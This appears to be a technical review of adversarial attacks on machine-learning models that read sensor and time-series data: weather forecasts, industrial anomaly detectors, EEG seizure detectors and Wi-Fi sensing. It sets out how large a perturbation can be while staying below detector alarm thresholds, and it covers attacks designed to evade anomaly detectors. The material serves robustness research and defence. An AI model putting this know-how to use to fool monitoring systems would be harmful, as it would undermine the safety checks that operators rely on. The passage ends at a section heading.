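*White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2023) reports that FGSM succeeded 92.7% of the time against a network that recognises individual transmitters, using a perturbation 40 dB weaker than the signal, or 0.01% of its power. At the same power, projected gradient descent succeeded 94.6% of the time, and white noise seldom affected the network. If the received signal is 30 dB stronger than the noise, such a perturbation has a tenth of the noise power.

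Noise can also weaken an attack if it enters after the perturbation. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) simulated this for a radio classifier. With enough added noise, universal perturbations did no more damage than noise alone, while projected gradient descent remained effective.

### Weather observations altered within measurement error

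In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) applied the noise standard to a far larger input. They attacked GenCast, a Google model that forecasts global weather from two recent states of the atmosphere. Each state holds more than five million values at 65,160 grid points. Forecasters estimate these values by combining observations with an earlier short-range forecast. The background error is the difference between that forecast and the final estimate.

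The researchers allowed their attack to increase the noise by at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. They argued that this is less than one of the roughly 100 weather satellites contributes. The white-box attack used 50 iterations and was designed for models like GenCast. It limited the standard deviation of the perturbation for each weather variable, so its budget is closer to an energy norm than to FGSM's ε, which limits the largest change to any single value.

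The researchers chose 100 sites from the world's 1,000 largest population centres, picked a random time in 2022 for each, and altered the data from two days before that time. The attack needed a noise increase of about 0.08% on average to create a false forecast of extreme wind or temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain. At the full 0.25%, it raised the forecast temperature by 24.6 °C and the average wind speed over 12 hours by 30.7 metres per second. The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentages in these experiments refer to the amount of added noise, and the attack could alter values across the whole grid.

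Imgrund and colleagues used a chi-square test for increased variance, a form of the energy test, to check whether a defender could notice the change. They assumed conditions that favour the defender, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a constant variance that the defender knows exactly. For comparison, they included two existing attacks on other models that, like GenCast, remove noise step by step.

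| Attack | Detected, wind | Detected, temperature | Detected, rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | Over 99.99% | 99.92% | Over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| New attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The older attacks were easier to detect than the new one because they needed more noise to produce the same false forecast. The study did not include FGSM, but FGSM takes only one step, so it would probably also need more noise and be easier to detect.

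These detection rates are hard to interpret because the paper gives no false-alarm rate. A test for increased variance flags altered data at least as often as clean data. So if one threshold applied to all three variables, the 0.20% detection rate for rain means that the test flagged at most 0.2% of clean states, which is a very strict threshold. If all the wind attacks were equally strong, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about a quarter of them or more. For a model that receives new data every 12 hours, a 5% rate would mean about one false alarm every ten days.

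Imgrund and colleagues concluded that statistical detection is not a viable defence. Their detection rates alone don't establish this, since they depend on a very strict threshold. A stronger reason is that the true error variance changes and forecasters know it only roughly, so a real test would perform worse than this ideal one. The researchers also argued, without testing it, that forecasters' existing checks for plausibility and for consistency in time and space would miss the perturbations.

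### What an alarm threshold lets through

Some industrial plants check sensor readings against a model of the physical process. For example, if a tank with a floor area of 1.5 m² gains 2 m³ of water per hour, its level should rise by about 0.4 mm per second. If FGSM lowers one reading by 5 mm and raises the next, a second later, by 5 mm, the level appears to jump by about 10 mm. That would require a net inflow of about 54 m³ per hour, far more than the 2 m³ per hour indicated by the flow meters.

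The check has to tolerate some splashing, so suppose it raises an alarm only for jumps above 12 mm. If the readings have no other error, an ε of up to about 5.8 mm can never trigger it. Checking hourly totals instead would not help, because FGSM changes the difference between any two levels by at most 2ε. An ε of 5 mm therefore causes an error of at most 0.015 m³ in an hourly gain of 2 m³. Unlike a leak, a jagged perturbation is easier to detect over short intervals than over long ones.

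Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, describe a more general version of this check. A Kalman filter, which is a method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, predicts each reading. The detector then calculates

$$z = r^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r$$

where *r* is the list of residuals from all sensors at one moment and Σ is their normal covariance. For independent sensors, *z* is simply the sum of the squared residuals, each measured in its own standard deviations. The operator sets the threshold from an acceptable false-alarm rate. With one sensor and a rate of 5%, the detector ignores any residual within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% widens that range to 3.29.

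A detector can also combine *z* from several time steps. The windowed version adds up *z* over a fixed number of steps. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method keeps a running total of *z*, subtracts a fixed amount called the bias at each step, and never lets the total fall below zero. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017) compared these detectors in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, using a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column below gives the largest constant deviation, combined over the three sensors, that avoids an alarm.

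| Detector | Setting | Value of *z* allowed per step | Largest constant deviation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time step | Threshold 7.81 | 7.81 | 2.8 |
| Window of 4 steps | Threshold 21.03 | 5.26 | 2.3 |
| Window of 50 steps | Threshold 179.58 | 3.59 | 1.9 |
| CUSUM | Bias 3 | 3 | 1.7 |

The thresholds determine the deviations. Tunga and colleagues' formula for windows gives smaller values, which would leave most of the threshold unused.

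Longer windows reduce the deviation that can go undetected, but only down to a limit. Three sensors produce an average *z* of 3 from noise alone, so a detector with a lower allowance would raise constant alarms. The attack in this comparison exploits the limit by replacing the noise with a steady deviation of the same energy, which requires knowing each reading and the detector's prediction. FGSM adds to the noise instead of replacing it, so it can add less before the detector raises an alarm. A separate check that the average residual is zero would catch the steady deviation.

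No single detector therefore determines, for every attack, the largest change that can go unnoticed. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), a study of early warnings for industrial plants, notes that an attacker who knows enough about the system can evade checks that rely only on the readings. Operators can respond with active checks, such as adding a small known signal to the control commands and looking for its effect in the sensor data. But a signal strong enough to be useful may disturb the process more than is acceptable in a safety-critical plant.

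### Attacks on the anomaly detector itself

Many newer detectors are neural networks trained to recognise normal sensor data, so FGSM can target the detector directly. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, attacked three of them with FGSM and 40-step projected gradient descent. They set ε to 0.1 and justified this value on the grounds that the data were standardised, but did not compare it with any sensor's noise.

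The table gives the white-box results for two of the detectors. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of anomalies that the detector finds).

| Detector and data | F1 without attack | F1 under FGSM | F1 under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED, synthetic data | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 |
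| MTAD-GAT, soil moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 |
| MTAD-GAT, computer servers | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 |

The third detector, CLMPPCA, monitored a Korean satellite. FGSM raised its prediction errors to between 3 and 30 times their normal size across ten subsystems, and projected gradient descent raised them to between 5 and 42 times. Perturbations computed on simpler substitute models also harmed all three detectors, though less severely.

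An operator would see that something was wrong during these attacks, even without knowing the cause. Tariq and colleagues report that CLMPPCA's errors stayed above the alarm threshold throughout the attack, and that MTAD-GAT raised many false alarms on the rover data. The attacks still do damage, because a detector that constantly sounds an alarm can no longer identify a real fault. To hide a fault, an attacker would need a perturbation that lowers the anomaly score, and the study does not report separate results for that goal.

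The MSCRED result is harder to interpret. The paper states that the detector labelled everything as an anomaly, which would give a recall of 100% and a precision of about 1%, the share of anomalies in the data. But the paper reports a recall of 50% and a precision of 49%. Those figures would fit a detector that raised no alarms, if the researchers averaged each metric over the normal and anomalous classes. However, the plotted anomaly scores, which they describe as always above the threshold, support the claim of constant alarms.

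*ARTA* (2026) trains anomaly detectors to withstand changes concentrated at particular moments. A second network finds the moments that most affect the detector's score and blends the readings there towards each sensor's average. The training deliberately leaves out small noise, on the grounds that smoothing and other standard techniques already deal with it. A detector that withstands concentrated changes may not withstand FGSM, which spreads small changes over the whole record.

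### Detectors designed to find adversarial perturbations

Other researchers build detectors specifically for adversarial perturbations. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) argues that standard attacks leave easily detected artefacts in time series, and proposes an attack designed to evade both people and anomaly detectors. Altering the data less often can also make an attack harder to detect. *INTARG* (2026) studies an attack on forecasting models that alters the data only when the model's confidence is high, and reports lower detectability than its baseline.

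*INTARG* also describes two approaches to detection. One summarises each series with a few simple statistics and looks for outliers. The other measures local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in around a given input. *AEGIS* (2026), which concerns cameras, notes that this measure and the Mahalanobis distance work well in controlled tests but often become less effective with deeper networks and complex, high-dimensional data. It is an open question whether the same happens with other sensors, though multichannel records are also high-dimensional.

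*ReLATE+* (2025) checks time series for attacks using a Fourier transform, which describes the frequencies in the whole record, and a wavelet transform, which captures brief local changes. The system uses whichever gives the higher detection score. On unaltered data, this rule caused a false alarm for one dataset because the Fourier score was high, although the wavelet score was correctly low. Taking the higher score helps to catch perturbations that only one method can find, but it also means that a false alarm from either method becomes a false alarm for the system. If each method wrongly flagged 5% of clean records, independently of the other, the combined system would flag almost 10%.

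## How much small budgets changed outputs on recorded sensor data

An unnoticed perturbation may do no harm. Suppose a vibration monitor gives a pump a 90% probability of having a worn bearing, and an engineer inspects every pump the monitor labels "worn". Altering the recording could cause four kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Example | What a study has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Changed score | The probability falls from 90% to 70% | The model's numerical output before and after |
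| Changed label | The probability falls to 40% and the label becomes "healthy" | Accuracy, or the share of labels that change |
| Changed decision | The engineer cancels the inspection | What people or control systems do with the output |
| Damage in the world | The bearing breaks and floods the plant room | Cost, injury or lost production |

A score can change without changing the label, as in the fall to 70%. Even a wrong label may not change the engineer's decision, since the engineer may also notice that the pump is hot. And if the inspection is cancelled, this does no damage as long as the bearing was sound.

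Nearly all FGSM studies on sensor data measure scores or labels, which requires only a trained model and recordings with known answers. Research on share prices has also measured financial impact. In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) attacked a network that turns 30 days of Google share prices into a buy or sell signal, and used a trading simulation to assess the financial impact. This is easy to simulate because a fixed rule can turn each signal into a purchase or sale at a known price. Simulating the impact in a hospital or factory would require a model of how staff respond.

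### The UCR archive at a budget of 0.1

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues measured how perturbations changed the labels predicted by a residual network, which they trained separately on each of the 85 datasets in the UCR archive. The network has nine convolutional layers, which slide short filters along the series to pick up local patterns. It then averages the results over time and converts them into a probability for each class. The researchers kept the archive's split between training and test series and altered only the test series.

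At an ε of 0.1, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and the basic iterative method reduced it by 56.89%. The researchers did not report how the series were scaled. If each series was standardised, as is usual in this archive, the FGSM budget corresponds to a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 20 dB. The researchers did not test random noise of the same size, so their results do not separate the effect of the chosen signs from the effect of any perturbation that large.

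The average falls in accuracy, including the 43.2%, are almost certainly in percentage points rather than relative to the original accuracy. A fall of 43.2 percentage points would take a network from 80% accuracy to about 37%, while a relative fall would take it to about 45%. The evidence comes from the Beef dataset, which contains light spectra of pure beef and of beef mixed with offal. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report falls on this dataset of 56.7% under FGSM and 66.7% under the iterative attack. In percentage points, these correspond to 17 and 20 of the 30 test series. In *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021) used the same trained networks and report 76.7% accuracy on unaltered Beef data, or 23 series. A relative fall of 66.7% would therefore be 15.3 series, which is impossible because the number must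 be whole.

On the Beef dataset, Rathore and colleagues measured accuracies of 13.3% under FGSM and 0% under the iterative method, compared with 20% and 10% in the earlier study by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. Part of the gap probably arose because the earlier study used the network's own predictions as labels. If a prediction was already wrong, the attack pushed the series away from the wrong answer and could make the prediction correct. Rathore and colleagues avoided this problem by using the true labels.

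### Engine noise, electricity demand and food

The FordA dataset contains recordings of engine noise, each with 500 readings, and the task is to detect whether a particular fault is present. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that FGSM lowered accuracy by 57.9 percentage points and the iterative attack by 70.2. Accuracy cannot have started above 100%, so it ended at no more than 42.1% and 29.8%, respectively. Both are below the 50% that guessing would achieve if the two labels are equally common. Random noise strong enough to hide the fault would reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing, so a result well below that level means that the attack steered the network towards the wrong answer.

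When the researchers increased ε on FordA, the iterative attack brought accuracy close to zero, while FGSM became less effective because its single large step can overshoot. Rathore and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on the Car dataset, and on most of their others, fell as ε rose and then levelled off or recovered slightly. They suggest that a very large ε distorts the signal so much that the network predicts classes at random. That would explain why accuracy returns towards chance, but the perturbation is no longer small at that point.

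The ItalyPowerDemand dataset, used to tell winter from summer electricity demand, has the shortest series in the archive, with 24 values each. It was the second-hardest dataset for both attacks, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues needed an ε of at least 0.3 to change the label of the series they plotted. On standardised data, an ε of 0.3 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.5 dB, compared with 20 dB at 0.1, because the perturbation has nine times the energy per reading.

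The researchers motivate several of these tests with possible fraud, such as hiding an engine fault or passing off adulterated beef as pure, but their accuracy figures count all misclassifications equally. On FordA, a healthy engine labelled faulty counts as much as a faulty engine labelled healthy, although only the second error hides a fault. On Beef, mistaking beef adulterated with heart for beef adulterated with kidney counts as an error, although an inspector would reject both samples.

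The success rate of a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label, is a closer measure of harmful decisions than the fall in accuracy. Rathore and colleagues tried every wrong label for every Beef series, making 120 attempts. One FGSM step produced the intended label in 34.2% of them, and the iterative attack did so in 84.2%. Across their 54 datasets, targeted FGSM succeeded in 24% of attempts on average. At least with a single step, producing a specific wrong label is therefore much harder than the fall in accuracy suggests.

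Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also tested the altered series on a second network with a different design, trained on the same data. The second network's accuracy fell by 38.2 points under FGSM and 42.8 under the iterative attack. The iterative attack's advantage over FGSM shrank from about 14 points on the original network to fewer than 5 on the second, so much of what it gained from extra steps was specific to the original network.

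### Results for individual datasets

Rathore and colleagues limited their study to the 54 UCR datasets with more than two classes and kept ε at 0.1. In their results, the network's accuracy averages 80.2% without an attack, 30.6% under FGSM and 16.0% under the iterative method. The drop under FGSM varied widely between datasets, with less than 20 percentage points lost on seven and more than 80 on another seven.

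| Dataset | What it contains | No attack | FGSM | Iterative attack | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | Simulated chlorine levels in water pipes | 83.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 37.1% |
| Cricket_Y | Wrist acceleration | 80.5% | 14.6% | 2.6% | 52.6% |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll | Hand acceleration | 86.2% | 17.1% | 0% | 35.6% |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | Household electricity use | 78.9% | 41.6% | 14.4% | 33.3% |
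| Trace | Nuclear plant instruments | 100% | 58.0% | 52.0% | 34.0% |
| synthetic_control | Simulated control charts | 100% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| Two_Patterns | Simulated up and down steps | 100% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 100% |

The last column shows that FGSM can seriously understate the damage a budget allows. A universal perturbation with the same budget cannot adapt to each series as FGSM does, yet it left the network with 34% accuracy on Trace, compared with 58% under FGSM. It did more damage than FGSM on ten of the 54 datasets.

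Some wrong labels would be easy to notice in practice. FGSM reduced accuracy on the three-class Meat dataset from 98.3% to 33.3%, the accuracy the network would have if it gave every sample the same label. A food laboratory that identified every sample as the same meat for a week would probably check its equipment before acting on the results.

### Movement sensors on the wrist and in the hand

Several of these datasets contain the kind of acceleration data that wearable devices record. The three Cricket datasets each hold one axis of wrist acceleration, recorded while people made an umpire's hand signals. The uWave datasets contain gestures recorded with a hand-held accelerometer. Rathore and colleagues found the following accuracies at an ε of 0.1.

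| Recording | No attack | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist signals, x axis | 79.0% | 26.2% | 10.5% |
| Wrist signals, y axis | 80.5% | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| Wrist signals, z axis | 81.5% | 17.9% | 5.9% |
| Hand gestures, x axis | 78.0% | 26.2% | 0.9% |
| Hand gestures, y axis | 66.7% | 20.1% | 0.2% |
| Hand gestures, z axis | 75.0% | 30.3% | 1.0% |
| Hand gestures, all three axes | 86.2% | 17.1% | 0% |

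Joining the three gesture axes into one long series gave the highest accuracy on unaltered data and the lowest under attack. The extra readings helped the network recognise gestures but also gave the attack more values to change. The result fits the earlier arithmetic for linear models, although the researchers trained a separate network for each version, so the number of readings was not the only difference.

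A budget of 0.1 in standardised units can be far larger than the sensor's noise. For the accelerometer in the earlier examples, it is 43 times the noise. These results therefore do not show how a perturbation below the noise floor would affect outputs.

If a device carries out each recognised gesture as a command, a wrong label also leads directly to a wrong command. By contrast, a few wrongly labelled windows may barely affect the total in a system that summarises a person's activity over a day.

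### Forecasts of electricity use and disk failure

For forecasting models, researchers usually measure how much the error changes. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, tested two long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process a series step by step and carry information forward. The first predicted a household's daily power use from the previous day's electrical measurements, scaled from 0 to 1. The second predicted how many days a hard disk had left from its internal health readings, scaled from 0 to 255.

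The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) on test data. Without an attack, the RMSE was 0.076 for the household data and 0.072 for the disk data.

| Data | ε | Share of the input scale | Error under FGSM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | 0.05 | 5% | 0.117 | 54% |
| Household power | 0.10 | 10% | 0.174 | 128% |
| Household power | 0.25 | 25% | 0.375 | 390% |
| Hard disks | 3 | 1.2% | 0.124 | 73% |
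| Hard disks | 7 | 2.7% | 0.215 | 201% |
| Hard disks | 11 | 4.3% | 0.298 | 317% |

The iterative attack increased error more than the fast gradient sign method did at every budget. It raised the error on the household data to 0.203 at an ε of 0.1, and the error on the disk data to 0.361 at an ε of 11. The researchers did not compare either attack with random noise.

Krishan and colleagues also tried budgets from 0.05 to 0.2 on the disk data. FGSM raised the error by only 0.92% to 3.87%, and they concluded that this network was "inherently robust" to small ε. The input scale is a simpler explanation. A change of 0.2 is less than 0.1% of the disk data's 0 to 255 range, but 20% of the household range. Relative to its input range, the disk network was more sensitive. A change of 4.3% roughly quadrupled its error, whereas 5% raised the household error by about half.

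The percentage increases can also make an ordinary response look dramatic. Suppose the household forecast simply moves by ε in whichever direction makes its error worse. If the original errors follow a bell curve, the new RMSE is

$$\sqrt{s^2 + 2\epsilon s\sqrt{2/\pi} + \epsilon^2}$$

where *s* is the original RMSE. With *s* = 0.076 and ε = 0.1, this gives 0.167, close to the reported 0.174. So the reported increase of 128% is about what would happen if a change of 0.1 in the inputs moved the forecast by 0.1. At ε = 0.25, the formula gives 0.314 and the reported error is 0.375, so the network amplified the larger perturbation somewhat. A more accurate forecaster would show a larger percentage increase for the same movement, because its original error is smaller.

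The paper's main figures, increases of 248% for the household and 223% for the disks, are averages over five budgets and two attacks. Adding a sixth, larger budget would raise both averages even with the same networks, while including the small budgets that hardly affected the disk network would lower the disk average.

The disk results also show that an attack can increase a network's error without changing the decision based on its output. The network was tested on disks within five days of failure. If its error is measured in days, as the plots suggest, the strongest FGSM attack raised it from just under two hours to about seven. A technician who replaces any disk with less than a week left would replace these disks either way. But a seven-hour error could matter to someone trying to copy data from a disk with six hours left.

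Krishan and colleagues describe the altered household inputs as almost imperceptible, but their plots include values below zero. Zero is the lowest reading in the unaltered data on this scale, so a range check could detect some of the larger perturbations without knowledge of the attack.

### Seizure detection from brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that label five-second EEG recordings as seizure or no seizure. Their data came from 22 children with epilepsy, and half of the 1,404 test recordings were of seizures.

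A preprocessing step turned each second of the recording into four maps of the head, one for each frequency band, with higher values where the activity was stronger. The networks received these maps instead of the voltages. The researchers applied FGSM to the maps and then converted the changes back into an altered EEG recording. They tested four network designs and, unlike the other studies discussed so far, compared the attack with random noise.

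| Network | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | FGSM, ε = 0.5 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, strongest responses kept | 92% | 42% | 17% | 12% | 84% |
| Convolutional, filters over time | 92% | 34% | 15% | 9% | 81% |
| LSTM | 93% | 68% | 56% | 53% | 84% |
| Mixed LSTM | 94% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 79% |

The random noise changed the maps by a root-mean-square of 0.69, more than FGSM did at its largest budget (0.50 to 0.53). Yet the networks lost only 8 to 15 points with the noise, compared with 36 to 83 with FGSM. (The paper gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.5, but a change of 0.69 fits a variance of 0.5 better.) On these data, the direction of the perturbation mattered more than its size.

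The mixed LSTM looks fairly resistant in the table partly because FGSM takes only a single step, which makes it a weak attack. Other attacks did more damage. At an ε of 0.1, projected gradient descent reduced the model's accuracy to 52%, compared with 72% under FGSM.

Yu and colleagues call the perturbations small because an ε of 0.5 is 1% of the largest map value, 50. That percentage is a poor guide to the perturbation's relative size where the map values are close to zero. The change in the EEG itself is more informative. For the mixed LSTM, the root-mean-square change was 0.024 to 0.036 in the normalised recording. If "normalised" means a standard deviation of 1, the signal-to-perturbation ratio was about 29 to 32 dB, so the perturbation was weaker than in the UCR tests, where the ratio was 20 dB.

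The researchers then gave the altered recordings to networks that read the EEG voltages directly, and these networks lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy. A second version of the attack, applied to the same recordings, also used these networks' gradients. The researchers adjusted it so that its perturbation had the same energy as the first. At a change of 0.024, the accuracy of one of these networks fell from 84% to 28%.

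All these figures are based on the labels the network assigned. Accuracy combines missed seizures with false alarms, which have different consequences for a patient. The study did not test whether a doctor who could see the recording would accept the network's label.

### FGSM in a 2026 comparison

*GENADA*, published in August 2026, trains a separate network to produce perturbations and compares it with FGSM and a ten-step iterative version of FGSM. It uses three UCR datasets with two classes each: PowerCons (household electricity use), GunPoint (the motion of a hand either drawing a gun or pointing a finger), and Strawberry (light spectra of fruit purée). The data were normalised and ε was between 0.3 and 0.4, or about 8 to 10.5 dB if the standard deviation was 1. These budgets are three to four times the budget in the 2019 tests.

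The study reports the fooling rate, the share of series whose predicted label changes. This differs from a drop in accuracy because a wrong prediction that becomes correct also counts as a change. In each cell, the first figure is for FGSM and the second is for the iterative attack.

| Dataset | LSTM | PatchTST | ResCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 36.1% / 11.3% | 38.2% / 67.4% | 38.2% / 88.7% |
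| GunPoint | 53.3% / 82.0% | 87.6% / 96.9% | 6.4% / 98.9% |
| Strawberry | 82.4% / 87.3% | 62.9% / 89.3% | 22.7% / 96.9% |

PatchTST is a transformer, a type of network that weighs different parts of its input against each other, and ResCNN is a convolutional network. On GunPoint, FGSM changed 87.6% of PatchTST's labels but only 6.4% of ResCNN's. The iterative attack changed 98.9% of ResCNN's labels, so the low FGSM figure reflects a failed attack. A tester who ran only FGSM would wrongly conclude that ResCNN was far more robust than PatchTST.

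On PowerCons, the standard iterative attack changed only 11.3% of the LSTM's labels, less than a third of FGSM's rate. The iterative version of GENADA's own attack changed 67.4%, so the LSTM was vulnerable at this budget despite the standard attack's low rate.

### The results side by side

The decibel values below are correct only if the data had a standard deviation of 1, which the papers do not confirm. The forecasting study does not report enough about the spread of its inputs to convert its budgets to decibels, so the table gives them as a share of the input scale.

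| Study and data | ε as published | Size of the perturbation | No attack | FGSM | Iterative attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 85 datasets | 0.1 | 20 dB | Average not given | Accuracy down 43.2 points | Accuracy down 56.9 points | Not tested |
| Rathore and colleagues, 54 datasets | 0.1 | 20 dB | 80.2% accuracy | 30.6% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Krishan and colleagues, household power | 0.1 | 10% of scale | Error 0.076 | 0.174 | 0.203 | Not tested |
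| Krishan and colleagues, hard disks | 3 | 1.2% of scale | Error 0.072 | 0.124 | 0.134 | Not tested |
| Yu and colleagues, EEG, mixed LSTM | 0.1 on the maps | 32 dB in the EEG | 94% accuracy | 72% | 52% | 79%, with a larger change |
| *GENADA*, GunPoint, PatchTST | 0.3 to 0.4 | 8 to 10.5 dB | Not given | 87.6% of labels changed | 96.9% | Not tested |
| *GENADA*, GunPoint, ResCNN | 0.3 to 0.4 | 8 to 10.5 dB | Not given | 6.4% of labels changed | 98.9% | Not tested |

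The ε column cannot be used to rank these studies by severity, because the values apply to different kinds of data. Of the four rows with an ε of exactly 0.1, two are for UCR series, one is for readings scaled from 0 to 1, and one is for maps of brain activity. The largest ε, 3, is for one of the smaller perturbations.

### Why equal budgets do not have equal effects

Converting every budget to standardised units would put them on the same scale, but equal budgets would still affect datasets differently. Rathore and colleagues used the same ε and the same type of network on all 54 of their datasets, and the fall in accuracy ranged from 0 to 89 points.

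Some of this variation comes from the number of readings, *n*, because the energy norm grows with √*n* for a given ε. For a FordA series of 500 readings, an ε of 0.1 gives an energy norm of 2.24. For an ItalyPowerDemand series of 24 readings, the same ε gives 0.49, and an ε of 0.3 gives 1.47. The shorter series needed a larger ε, but its overall perturbation was still smaller than FordA's.

The gap between the classes also matters and may explain why small budgets had so little effect on some simulated data. On Two_Patterns, even the iterative attack lowered accuracy only from 100% to 96.7%. The classes in that dataset differ in the order of large upward and downward steps, which a change of 0.1 cannot reverse. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues similarly suggest that people designed such datasets around differences that are obvious to them. Simulated data can still be easy to attack, though. Only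 half of the archive's simulated datasets were among the six hardest to attack, and FGSM left the network with only 1.6% accuracy on the simulated chlorine data.

High accuracy on unaltered data does not guarantee robustness to FGSM. Rathore and colleagues link FGSM's small effect on Two_Patterns and synthetic_control partly to the high accuracy on those datasets before the attack. But on OSULeaf, a set of leaf outlines, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 15.7% under FGSM. A network can classify nearly every recording correctly while relying on differences that a small perturbation can erase.

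A small effect can also mean that the network had learned very little. On DiatomSizeReduction, FGSM did not change the network's accuracy, which was only 30.1% before the attack. The network had only 16 training examples, and both studies attribute its low accuracy to overfitting, meaning that it fitted those examples too closely to work on new ones. The iterative attack reduced accuracy to 3.9%, so even this network was not robust at an ε of 0.1.

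## Whether the perturbation could reach a working sensor system

In the experiments of the previous section, researchers changed numbers in a file after a sensor had recorded them. An attacker could do much the same to a working system by breaking into the device that holds the readings and changing them before the model receives them. The attacker could instead change what the sensor measures, for instance by shaking an accelerometer or transmitting a radio signal.

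The second task is much harder. In a file, a tester can add 0.03 *g* to one accelerometer reading and subtract 0.03 *g* from the next. To get the same two readings from a real accelerometer that records 50 times a second, an attacker would have to push the device one way and then the other within a fiftieth of a second, with exactly the right force.

### Why a physical perturbation is harder

FGSM needs the complete input to compute a perturbation. If a model reads ten-second windows of 500 accelerometer readings, the gradient for the first reading depends on the last one. The attacker therefore can't compute the change to the first reading until ten seconds after the sensor recorded it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, raise this objection to earlier attacks on time series. In their example, a voice command has already reached the phone or smart speaker by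 the time the attacker has computed the perturbation.

A perturbation prepared in advance avoids this problem but has to start at the right moment. In the earlier illustration with 500 independent readings, FGSM at an ε of 0.1 flipped 97.5% of decisions. Suppose the signs vary independently from one reading to the next and the perturbation arrives one reading late. Each change is then multiplied by the wrong weight, so the signs are effectively random and the perturbation flips only about 3% of decisions. Delays matter less when the signs change more slowly. If each block of ten readings shares a sign, a delay of one reading affects only one reading per block, and the perturbation still flips about 96% of decisions.

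Many systems also smooth their readings before the model receives them. Suppose the model receives the average of the last five readings, and the attacker wants to move these averages alternately up and down by 0.03 *g*, which is an ε of 0.1 for the example accelerometer. Consecutive averages share four of their five readings, so a disturbance of up to ±*A* at the sensor can change the difference between them by at most 2*A*/5. Moving from −0.03 *g* to +0.03 *g* is a change of 0.06 *g*, so *A* must be at least 0.15 *g*, five times the change at the model input. A steady shift passes through the filter unchanged, so it needs a disturbance of only 0.03 *g*.

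Finally, channels on one device respond to the same events. Suppose a phone lies still and its three accelerometer axes read 0, 0 and 1 *g*. FGSM might change these to 0.03, −0.03 and 1.03 *g*. Tilting the phone slightly can produce the first two values, but the third axis would then read just under 1 *g*, because the three readings on a stationary device always have a combined magnitude of 1 *g*. Similarly, a single transmitted change to a radio signal reaches all of a receiver's antennas, so an attacker cannot choose a separate change for each.

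### A benchmark for Wi-Fi sensing

Wi-Fi sensing recognises people's movements from their effect on radio waves. The receiver estimates channel state information (CSI), which describes how the path between two antennas weakens each frequency in the signal and shifts its phase. A person walking through the room changes these values, and a neural network can learn to recognise the pattern.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025, revised 2026) studied how far physical limits would weaken an attack on such networks. They consider a worst-case radio attack intractable to compute, because a Wi-Fi receiver adjusts its gain and timing in ways that have no usable gradient. Instead, they altered the CSI after the receiver had extracted it, then repeated the attack with constraints that imitate a radio channel.

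The experiments used four public datasets. The two NTU-Fi datasets come from a laboratory and contain six activities and 14 people to identify. The two CSI-Bench datasets come from commercial devices in everyday surroundings and contain five activities and five people. Each NTU-Fi input has 85,500 values, and each CSI-Bench input has 14,000.

On each dataset they trained five networks:

- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes all the values as one long list
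- LeNet, a small convolutional network
- BiLSTM, which reads the series both forwards and backwards
- ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network
- TimeSformer, a transformer

The attack used an iterative method that is stronger than FGSM and adjusts its own step size. It ran for 100 steps from each of five random starting points. Its budget limited the perturbation's energy relative to the energy of each input. Any wrong label counted as a success for activity recognition, but identification required the label of a particular wrong person.

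| Signal-to-perturbation ratio | Activities, NTU-Fi | Activities, CSI-Bench | Identification, NTU-Fi | Identification, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 3.0% | 13.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 20 dB | 34.5% | 47.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 dB | 58.9% | 59.2% | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 dB | 64.8% | 69.4% | 17.6% | 13.4% |

Each success rate is an average over the five networks and over attacks with and without the physical constraints, and the individual results vary widely. For activities on CSI-Bench at 20 dB, the mean is 47.7% and the standard deviation is 46.4 percentage points. Success rates must lie between 0% and 100%, so a standard deviation that large means the attack nearly always worked in some settings and hardly ever in others.

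### What the physical constraints changed

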